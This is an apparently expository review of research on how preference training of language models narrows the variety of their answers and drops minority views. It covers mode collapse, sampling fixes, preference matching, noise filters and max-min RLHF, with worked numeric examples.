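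*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrary result. It argues that variety is only useful among outputs of acceptable quality, and calls this kind of variety *effective semantic diversity*. The study gave models from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Tulu 2 and Tulu 3 families 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran without errors, and two programs had the same meaning if they produced the same outputs on a set of test inputs, so no classifier was needed.

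Shypula and colleagues found that models trained on preferences had more effective diversity than base models or models trained only to imitate examples. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models usually wrote programs that did the same thing more often than models that had only imitated examples, but their higher quality more than made up for the repetition. Suppose one model writes eight working programs out of 32, all different, and another writes 24 working programs that do twelve different things. The second repeats itself more but still produces four more distinct programs.

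Part of the gain may come from the pairwise diversity formula, which, as printed, counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken code the other half would score about 0.5, although it had found only one working solution. The comparison among valid programs doesn't have this problem.

In the same study's creative writing test, with a language model as the judge, preference training made word choice more varied and themes more alike, unless the score also took quality into account. In programming, it reduced the variety of both words and code structure. So variety in wording and variety in meaning can change in opposite directions, and the direction depends on the task.

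*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison, measures how much stories vary in content, regardless of wording. The team asked base models and their instruction-tuned versions for stories beginning "Once upon a time". They used a language model to give each story one-word labels for eight attributes, such as its location, genre and main character's name, then calculated the entropy of the labels. They tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Larger base models produced more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models mostly produced less varied ones. Asking for several stories at once reduced the gap between base and instruction-tuned models but did not eliminate it.

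### Not all of the loss comes from preferences

The released models that Springer and colleagues compared went through several kinds of training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the loss came from the reward. Studies that measure a model after each stage are more informative. Zhang, Yu and colleagues generated poems with successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and measured how dissimilar the poems' embeddings were. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the drop therefore came before any training on preference data. Embeddings depend on vocabulary as well as content, so a lower score could mean less varied wording, less varied ideas, or both.

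In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) removed differences in wording by giving models a short list of options and the probability of choosing each one, for example 70% for A and 30% for B. They then sampled 200 answers and measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the instructions. For the OLMo 2 family, the error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The error rose similarly for Mistral-7B, from 0.20 to 0.45, although its makers describe only supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF.

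The example answers are one likely cause. Springer and colleagues trained models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the models trained on fewer topics wrote less varied stories. The markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply may also contribute. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that these markers made answers to open-ended requests more alike.

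The effect of preference training also differs between tasks. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. It also cites research that found the largest drop in variety during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during DPO in others. Improving only the reward model may therefore recover only part of the lost variety.

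### Why a higher temperature is not enough

The usual way to get more varied output is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities before it picks the next token. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T. If typicality bias were the only change, applying T = 1 + α/β to whole answers would in principle cancel the exponent the bias introduces. But models choose one token at a time, and flattening the probabilities also makes bad tokens more likely.

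*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two causes of this problem, based on a study of 14 language models. First, the models rank some tokens that would lead to a good answer below others that would lead to nonsense, so any cutoff either excludes good tokens or admits bad ones. Second, a few good tokens have nearly all the probability, and the remaining good tokens are mixed with bad ones in a long tail. Each bad token in the tail is unlikely, but there are so many that raising the temperature quickly gives them a large combined share of the probability.

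The losses multiply over the length of an answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit for the simplified case where all good tokens rank above all bad ones and probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. As the model's share of invalid output approaches zero, the effective share of valid answers it covers is at most 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of points with more than one good continuation. With ten such points, the limit is about 0.1%.

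The two causes need different fixes. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, a cutoff rule given only the number of valid tokens at each step achieved perfect coverage with no errors. The model had ranked the tokens correctly, but ordinary cutoff rules stopped in the wrong place. The same rule did not immediately give high diversity for random digits. For open-ended writing, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a filter that admitted only tokens judged valid for the first two steps. This raised embedding diversity to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff. The scores varied by about 0.15 between prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They leave open which stage of training causes the problem.

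### Matching the vote

If a small β turns a 60/40 vote into 98% for A, a natural remedy is to change the objective. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this problem preference collapse and proposes *preference matching*. In its simplest form, the method replaces the penalty for leaving the reference model with a bonus for the policy's own entropy:

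maximize (average of r) + H(π), which gives π*(y | x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)).

In the two-answer example, the policy outputs A 60% of the time, whatever probability the reference model gave it. Because the reference model no longer keeps the probability of gibberish low, and nonsensical strings far outnumber sensible ones, the method needs another way to exclude them. The paper develops a conditional version for this reason.

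Matching also treats each string separately, so with one version of A and three equally good versions of B, A again gets 33%. A developer who knew that the three texts were paraphrases could subtract log 3 from the reward of each, which would divide their weights by three and restore A to 60%. The correction is only as accurate as the semantic clustering used to identify the paraphrases.

A policy that matches the vote also reproduces any response noise in it. Where people hold firm views, random replies often give each group the wrong advice. The 60/40 mixture may still be useful for showing that opinions differ, but it doesn't indicate which answer a particular user wants.

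### Rewarding answers that differ in meaning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* instead changes the reward. Its method, DARLING, samples eight answers to a prompt, groups them by meaning with a classifier, and multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that mean something different. Suppose six answers say "tell them" and have a quality score of 1.2, while two say "keep quiet" and score 0.8. Each "tell them" answer differs from two of the other seven, so its reward is 1.2 × 2/7 = 0.34. Each "keep quiet" answer differs from six of the other seven, so its reward is 0.8 × 6/7 = 0.69. Training therefore makes "keep quiet" more likely. A new wording of "tell them" would get no extra reward, so the method encourages variety in meaning without encouraging variety in phrasing.

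Without the KL penalty, and with only these two meanings, the rewards balance when the policy says "tell them" 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 60% of the time. This matches the vote only because of where the scale starts. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, and adding five to both would move the balance to 6.2/12, or 52%. The method can keep the policy giving several answers, but it can't guarantee that their shares reflect what people want.

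After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model gave 5.49 different answers per prompt, compared with 2.08 after ordinary GRPO, and the 70-billion-parameter model gave 4.26, compared with 2.31. When asked four times for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, the larger model had said "Amazon" every time, but now suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach, and then Bellroy again for a different reason. GPT-4o also preferred the new models' answers more often. The count of different answers is a less independent test, because the classifier in the reward was trained on the same human labels that *NoveltyBench* uses to measure success.

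### Choosing the meaning first

Springer and colleagues separate the choice of what to say from the choice of how to say it. Their *annotation-anchored training* works in three steps:

1. During pretraining, the model sees documents with short labels in front of each passage, such as the topic, location and people involved. It learns to predict the labels as well as the text.
2. During supervised fine-tuning, the example answers also carry labels, but the model gets no training signal for predicting most of them. It learns how to write an answer for a given label, while its habits in choosing labels stay largely as they were.
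3. When a user asks something, the model first writes labels and then an answer that fits them.

The team trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters in this way. In the largest, the entropy of the story labels was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after standard fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method. The new method therefore recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in standard fine-tuning, compared with 73% for the smallest model and 56% for the middle one. Accuracy on standard reasoning tests hardly changed.

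These models are very small by current standards, and the method requires labels throughout pretraining. Adding them only during fine-tuning gave much less variety. The experiments also used no preference rewards, and later RLHF could still favor some labels over others. The method preserves the variety of the pretraining text, so for the friend question, the model would keep that text's mixture of advice, which may not resemble what annotators or users prefer.

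### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, also proposes a remedy of the same name that requires no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. The researchers argue that a collapsed model may have a single most likely joke, but its most likely list can contain several, with stated probabilities that follow the distribution it learned in pretraining. Their proof shows only that such a list could reproduce that distribution, so experiments are needed to test whether a model actually writes one.

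The team tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek R1. In creative writing, diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request. For Tulu 3 after DPO, diversity was about 30%, compared with 10.8% for direct requests and 45.4% for the base model.

People also rated the variety of pairs of outputs, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

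| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounts for nearly all of the improvement, while for poems and stories the probabilities seem to help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage to asking for probabilities on a different task, naming as many valid answers as possible to simple questions. With up to 50 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the valid ones when asked for all of them and 84.3% when asked for probabilities as well. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%. However, coverage doesn't measure the quality of the stated probabilities, which a plain list doesn't include.

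Jang and colleagues tested how accurately a model reproduces probabilities. When GPT-4o sampled one option at a time from a stated distribution, its average error was 0.52, but when it described the distribution in a single reply, the error was 0.03. On 100 questions from US opinion surveys, simulating 100 respondents one by one gave an error of 0.46 against the real results, while asking for the whole distribution at once gave 0.22. So a model that always gives the same answer may still contain fairly good information about how people's answers vary. A developer could use that information to mention several views in one reply, after merging any that differ only in wording.

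The method has no memory between requests, so two users can still receive the same list. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined this kind of repetition in the names that 20 models gave to characters in 44,782 stories. Banning overused names such as Elara moved the repetition to other names. When the software instead asked for several sets of names with probabilities and kept a running count of names already used, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Advice would be much harder to count than names because it would first need semantic clustering.

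### How much variety is right

Adding variety can make a model's answers less like people's. Skobelev and colleagues measure this with a *collision ratio*, the chance that two of a model's answers match divided by the chance that two human answers match. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, a higher ratio means the model's answers vary too little, and a lower ratio means they vary too much. In the friend example, two people give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a policy says A 98% of the time, two of its answers match 97% of the time, so its ratio is about 1.9.

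They tested two Gemma and two Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On questions from three large surveys, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured similarity in code structure, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model varied more than human programmers did. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and closer to 1 on the programming problems. This kind of training needs people's own answers, which votes between two candidate answers don't provide.

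The ratio measures only the amount of variety. A policy that outputs "keep quiet" 60% of the time and "tell them" 40% of the time also has a ratio of exactly 1, although it has swapped the majority and minority answers.

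## What happens to minority views

A model's answers can vary as much as people's do and still leave out some people's views. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical company that offers high school students a college admissions chatbot. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot say less about the grant. The answers get slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college.

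A student's income is hidden context here because it affects the votes but isn't given to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of users might have high incomes. To see how training affects the other 20%, suppose that answer G mentions the grant and answer N uses the space for something else, and that low-income students always choose G while high-income students always choose N.

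### From one in five to one in a million

If four annotators judge each pair, 41% of the pairs will have no low-income annotator, and the votes on those pairs will be unanimous for N. If five annotators judge each pair, low-income annotators will form a majority on only 6% of the pairs. Keeping only the majority's choice therefore cuts the support for G from 20% of the votes to 6% of the labels. A noise filter may remove those labels too, because they contradict most labels on similar questions.

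Clustering can also hide the dispute. If answers G and N share every sentence except the one about the grant, a program could easily classify them as paraphrases. The developer might then drop the pair or train the reward model to score both alike.

Suppose the developer avoids all of these mistakes and trains on soft labels. The reward gap is then log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which correctly predicts an 80/20 vote, but the gap doesn't depend on who cast the votes or how much they had at stake. If the reference model gave both answers equal odds, a β of 0.1 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, just as it turns a 60/40 vote into 98% for the winner. If recruiting twice as many low-income annotators raised G's share of the vote to 40%, G would still appear in only 1.7% of replies.

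### When a filter treats dissent as noise

Many noise filters remove labels that conflict with the labels on similar examples. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, build such a filter into reward model training. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. In this case, the program matches the recorded label of answer i with the reward model's prediction for answer j, at a cost of

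(distance between the embeddings of i and j)² + loss between the label of i and the prediction for j.

A match has a low penalty when the answers are similar and the label fits the prediction. The program only has to match a share κ of the data, so it leaves out the labels with the highest penalties, and the reward model learns from the rest. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the estimated share of wrong labels.

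In the college example, 20% of the labels on nearly identical answers favor G. If the developer estimates the noise at 20%, the optimal plan could leave out exactly those labels, and the remaining labels would all favor N. The filter would be working as designed, because the method assumes that each answer has one true value and treats any other label as an error.

To estimate how common noise is, the team ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable labeling errors, on five datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels in three of them, 39.0% in HH-RLHF, and 47.8% in SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

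The experiments can't show how many of the flagged labels reflect disagreement. Pan and colleagues tested their method only on the three datasets with few flagged labels. They converted the ratings to "good" or "bad", flipped some of the training labels (20% in the main experiment), and measured how well the reward model predicted the unaltered test labels. The squared error was 0.063 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training, and 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.089. This is good evidence that the filter helps with artificial errors, but none of the experiments included a group of people who consistently held a different view.

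The two high figures may not measure errors. A program that looks for unlikely labels could flag nearly half of a dataset whether the labels were coin flips or sincere votes that it can't predict from the text. HH-RLHF also combines votes made under two different instructions, so annotators who followed their instructions could give opposite labels to similar answers. Its 321,600 samples are twice the number of comparisons in its training set, which suggests that each answer got its own label, "chosen" or "rejected". A mediocre answer would then be correctly labeled "chosen" when paired with a worse answer and "rejected" when paired with a better one.

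Developers could learn more by asking annotators to judge a sample of the flagged items again. If most annotators made the same choice again, the filter would be removing stable preferences. Nobody can do this for SHP, because its labels come from the votes of anonymous Reddit users. Filters that remove whole annotators carry a similar risk, although Ghafouri and colleagues' estimate that such filters flip 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm is unreliable.

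### When noise looks like dissent

Keeping every dissenting label has its own costs. If ρ is the chance that a label is wrong, Pan and colleagues show that the expected training loss is

(1 − ρ) · loss against the true preference + ρ · loss against the wrong labels.

A model trained on every vote partly learns the annotators' mistakes. Suppose everyone prefers A to B but clicks on the wrong answer 10% of the time. With four annotators per pair, 34% of the pairs will have at least one vote for B. The soft labels will average 0.9, as if one person in ten preferred B, and a developer who wants to represent everybody may mistake these errors for a minority view and train the model to accommodate it.

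Careless votes can also hide a real minority. Suppose 5% of people prefer B, and everybody still makes a mistake 10% of the time. Mistaken votes for B make up 9.5% of all votes and sincere ones 4.5%, so about two thirds of the votes for B are mistakes. Neither keeping all the votes for B nor removing them all gives the right result.

Linking each person's votes solves most of this problem, because the developer can then discount single stray votes and keep consistent ones.

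### What else the Malaysian participants accepted

Even without a filter, keeping only the winning answer removes others that people would have accepted. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues based their prompts on discussions from Malaysian forums and social media about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models wrote the answers to each prompt. One answer was supposed to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, but the models didn't always follow this plan.

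Participants accepted more than one answer in 225 of 321 cases. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Training only on the winning answer would have dropped the second one.

Chua and colleagues also argue that picking winners distorts which answers seem popular:

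| Answer | Prompts where it won | Prompts where most participants accepted it | Total acceptances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| B | 36 | 80 | 220 |
| C | 14 | 73 | 193 |

B was accepted slightly more often than A, and A's apparently large lead in wins could come entirely from tie-breaking if the rule favored the first answer on the list. The paper allows an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, and 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner.

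The study provides less evidence about minority views than its subject suggests. The researchers counted an answer as part of the hidden consensus only if at least two of the three participants accepted it, so the 79% figure excludes views with only one supporter. They also assigned prompts at random, so people from outside a region may have judged questions about it. The researchers acknowledge that this could hide some support for local views.

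A national survey of Malaysian youth they cite, by the Merdeka Center, is better evidence that an overall split can hide differences between groups. Respondents divided 49% to 48% on whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) or treat everyone equally. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents supported equal treatment.

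Some of the discarded answers may also have said nearly the same thing as the winner. Chua and colleagues report that the models sometimes converged on safe, hedged positions on sensitive prompts. Accepting two such answers indicates tolerance for different wording, and dropping one loses little. The main results count acceptances whether or not the answers took different positions, so they can't show how often the answers differed only in wording.

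### Five ways to combine the same ratings

How developers combine ratings also changes the trained model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers on five scales, including toxicity. Raters gave different ratings to the same answer in 85% of cases.

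The researchers trained seven language models with DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings. They then used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' answers and pooled the results across models.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Keep the first person's rating | 0.146 |
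| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than keeping only the majority's rating. But averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all, and an average doesn't show whether anyone disagreed. If two people rate an answer 1 and a third rates it 5, the majority's rating is 1 and the rounded average is 2. The dissenter raises the average, but the model is trained on the same rating it would get if everybody had rated the answer 2.

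Averaging three ratings also reduces response noise, which may be why it did better than keeping one person's rating. The amount of data probably matters too, since if people disagreed about 85% of the answers, the unanimous version has only about 260 left to train on. The experiment supports using all the ratings, but lower toxicity doesn't show that the trained models serve minorities better.

Another experiment varied whose ratings the models learned from, using equal numbers from each group. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those of models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with training on conservatives'. The difference between training on White and Black participants' ratings was similar, at 0.046. These differences are smaller than the 0.084 difference between keeping every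 rating and keeping only the majority's.

People within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's α for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups, so a developer who knows only someone's gender, ethnicity or politics knows little about how that person will rate an answer.

### Covering, sampling and adapting

Ali and colleagues describe three ways to serve people with different views, which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model can present several reasonable answers, match the distribution of views in a population, or adapt to a particular perspective.

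Presenting several views works well in the college example. The chatbot can add "If your family's income is low, check whether you qualify for a Pell Grant", which takes everyone else a few seconds to read. It works less well when the user needs a decision. It also makes answers longer, and long answers are a common cause of disagreement.

If the supposed groups differ only in wording, an answer that lists them separately is repetitive and misleading. For example, "Some people would keep it to themselves, while others would stay out of it" makes one piece of advice look like a disagreement. Semantic clustering can prevent this, but if it merges too much, it may also delete the sentence about the grant.

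If the chatbot matches the population, 20% of its replies mention the grant, whoever is asking. Four out of five low-income students would still not hear about it, and one in five of the other students would get an answer they don't prefer. In total, 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of students would get the answer they prefer, compared with 80% if the chatbot always left the grant out. When the groups differ only in the wording they prefer, matching does little harm because users still get the same advice. However, a developer might measure the variety in phrasing and wrongly report that the model represents several groups.

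Adapting to the user could give all students the answer they prefer. The simplest way is to ask whether cost is a concern, because this puts income in the prompt, where the reward model can learn to use it. A latent-variable model could instead infer income from earlier choices, if it avoids posterior collapse. But new users have no earlier choices, so they would probably get the majority's answer at first.

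Confusing wording with substance does the most harm here. If the high-income annotators also happened to prefer brief answers, the model might treat a low-income student who likes brief answers as high-income and not mention the grant.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Max-min training, which Chakraborty and colleagues propose in *MaxMin-RLHF*, judges a policy by the group it serves worst. Once EM has fitted a reward r_u for each group u, the method looks for the policy that maximizes

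(lowest group average of r_u over the policy's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the program finds the group with the lowest value under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. If this makes another group the worst served, the next update uses that group's reward.

In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with opposite preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. Accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large.

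They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original model, Tulu 2 with 7 billion parameters. The preferences came from *Personalized Soups*, a 2023 study that contrasted instructions about the expertise an answer assumes, its level of detail and its friendliness. Each cell gives the win rates for the first and second groups.

| Preference | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, groups of 10 to 1 |
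| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Detail | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Friendliness | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Max-min training raised the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with a single reward trained on groups in a 10 to 1 ratio. But the max-min models apparently learned from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, the second group gained 2 to 8 points and the first group 1 to 2. With only 50 test prompts, even the largest gain could be due to chance. EM sorted every simulated user correctly, but Chakraborty and colleagues don't show that it can find a group as small as one user in eleven.

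The rule can also protect a group that has no views. Suppose EM puts the careless annotators in their own group. Their votes are random, so their fitted reward is close to zero for every answer. If the other groups' averages are above zero, the careless group is always the worst served, and training follows small accidental differences in its reward. The same could happen with a group that differs from the others only in a passing reaction to wording. Training could then make the advice worse for everyone else to change a phrase.

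### What one policy can do for people who differ

The max-min rule also depends on arbitrary constants. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so any constant can be added to one group's scores, and this can change which answer the rule picks. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores (plus a constant) ranks answers the same way whatever constants are added to each group's scores. They recommend weighting everyone equally, which gives the average score.

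To see the difference, suppose the students' preferences are less absolute than before:

| Answer | High-income score (80%) | Low-income score (20%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N, without the grant | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| G, with the grant | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.92 |

Leaving aside the KL penalty, the max-min policy gives answer G 28% of the time, because at that rate both groups have an average score of 0.83. If we add 4 to both low-income scores, the high-income group always has the lower score, so the policy never gives G. If we subtract 4 instead, it always gives G. In all three cases the votes are the same, and averaging the two groups' scores favors G by 0.12.

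A developer could fix the max-min rule by measuring each group's gain over the reference model, since any constant added to a group's reward would cancel. But when two groups want opposite things, any change from the reference model hurts one of them, so the choice of reference model largely determines the result. If the reference model mentioned the grant half the time, the max-min policy would do the same.

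Averaging people's scores can protect a small group with a lot at stake. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. That answer wins 56% of the votes, but its average score is lower than the other answer's.

Anonymous votes aren't enough to determine which answer has the higher average. In the table above, N would win 53% of the votes, although G has the higher average. N would also win 53% if all students shared the same slight preference for it, but then N would have the higher average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably distinguish such cases without information about the annotators.

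If every type of person votes once on each pair, a policy can be trained directly on the votes. Suppose there are two equally common types, whose scores favor G over N by −0.6 and 3. Their odds of voting for G are e^(−0.6) and e³. The product, e^2.4 or about 11 to 1, is the odds that both vote for G rather than both for N. Its exponent is twice the average gap of 1.2, so the pairs on which both types agree are enough to recover the average.

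The drawback is that training leaves out every pair on which the types disagree, which is 63% of the pairs in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that leads to the right policy has to discard the pairs on which the types disagree. To use all the data, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and relabeling the comparisons with the averages.

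The researchers tested the agreement method on simulated people who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. A policy trained with ordinary DPO ranked answers in the same order as the average score in 67.4% of test cases, compared with 71.7% for the agreement method. To train with the agreement method, they repeatedly drew votes from the three types until the votes agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded votes.

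Even with the right data, averaging Bradley–Terry gaps can give a preference about presentation more weight than an important need, because a gap measures how consistently someone chooses, not how much the choice matters to them. Suppose G contains a bulleted list and N doesn't. A student who avoids lists 99 times in 100 has a gap of 4.6 in favor of N, while a student who needs the grant and chooses G nine times in ten has a gap of 2.2 in favor of G. The first student's formatting preference would count about twice as much as the second student's need for financial aid. Putting both answers in the same format before collecting votes would remove this particular distortion.
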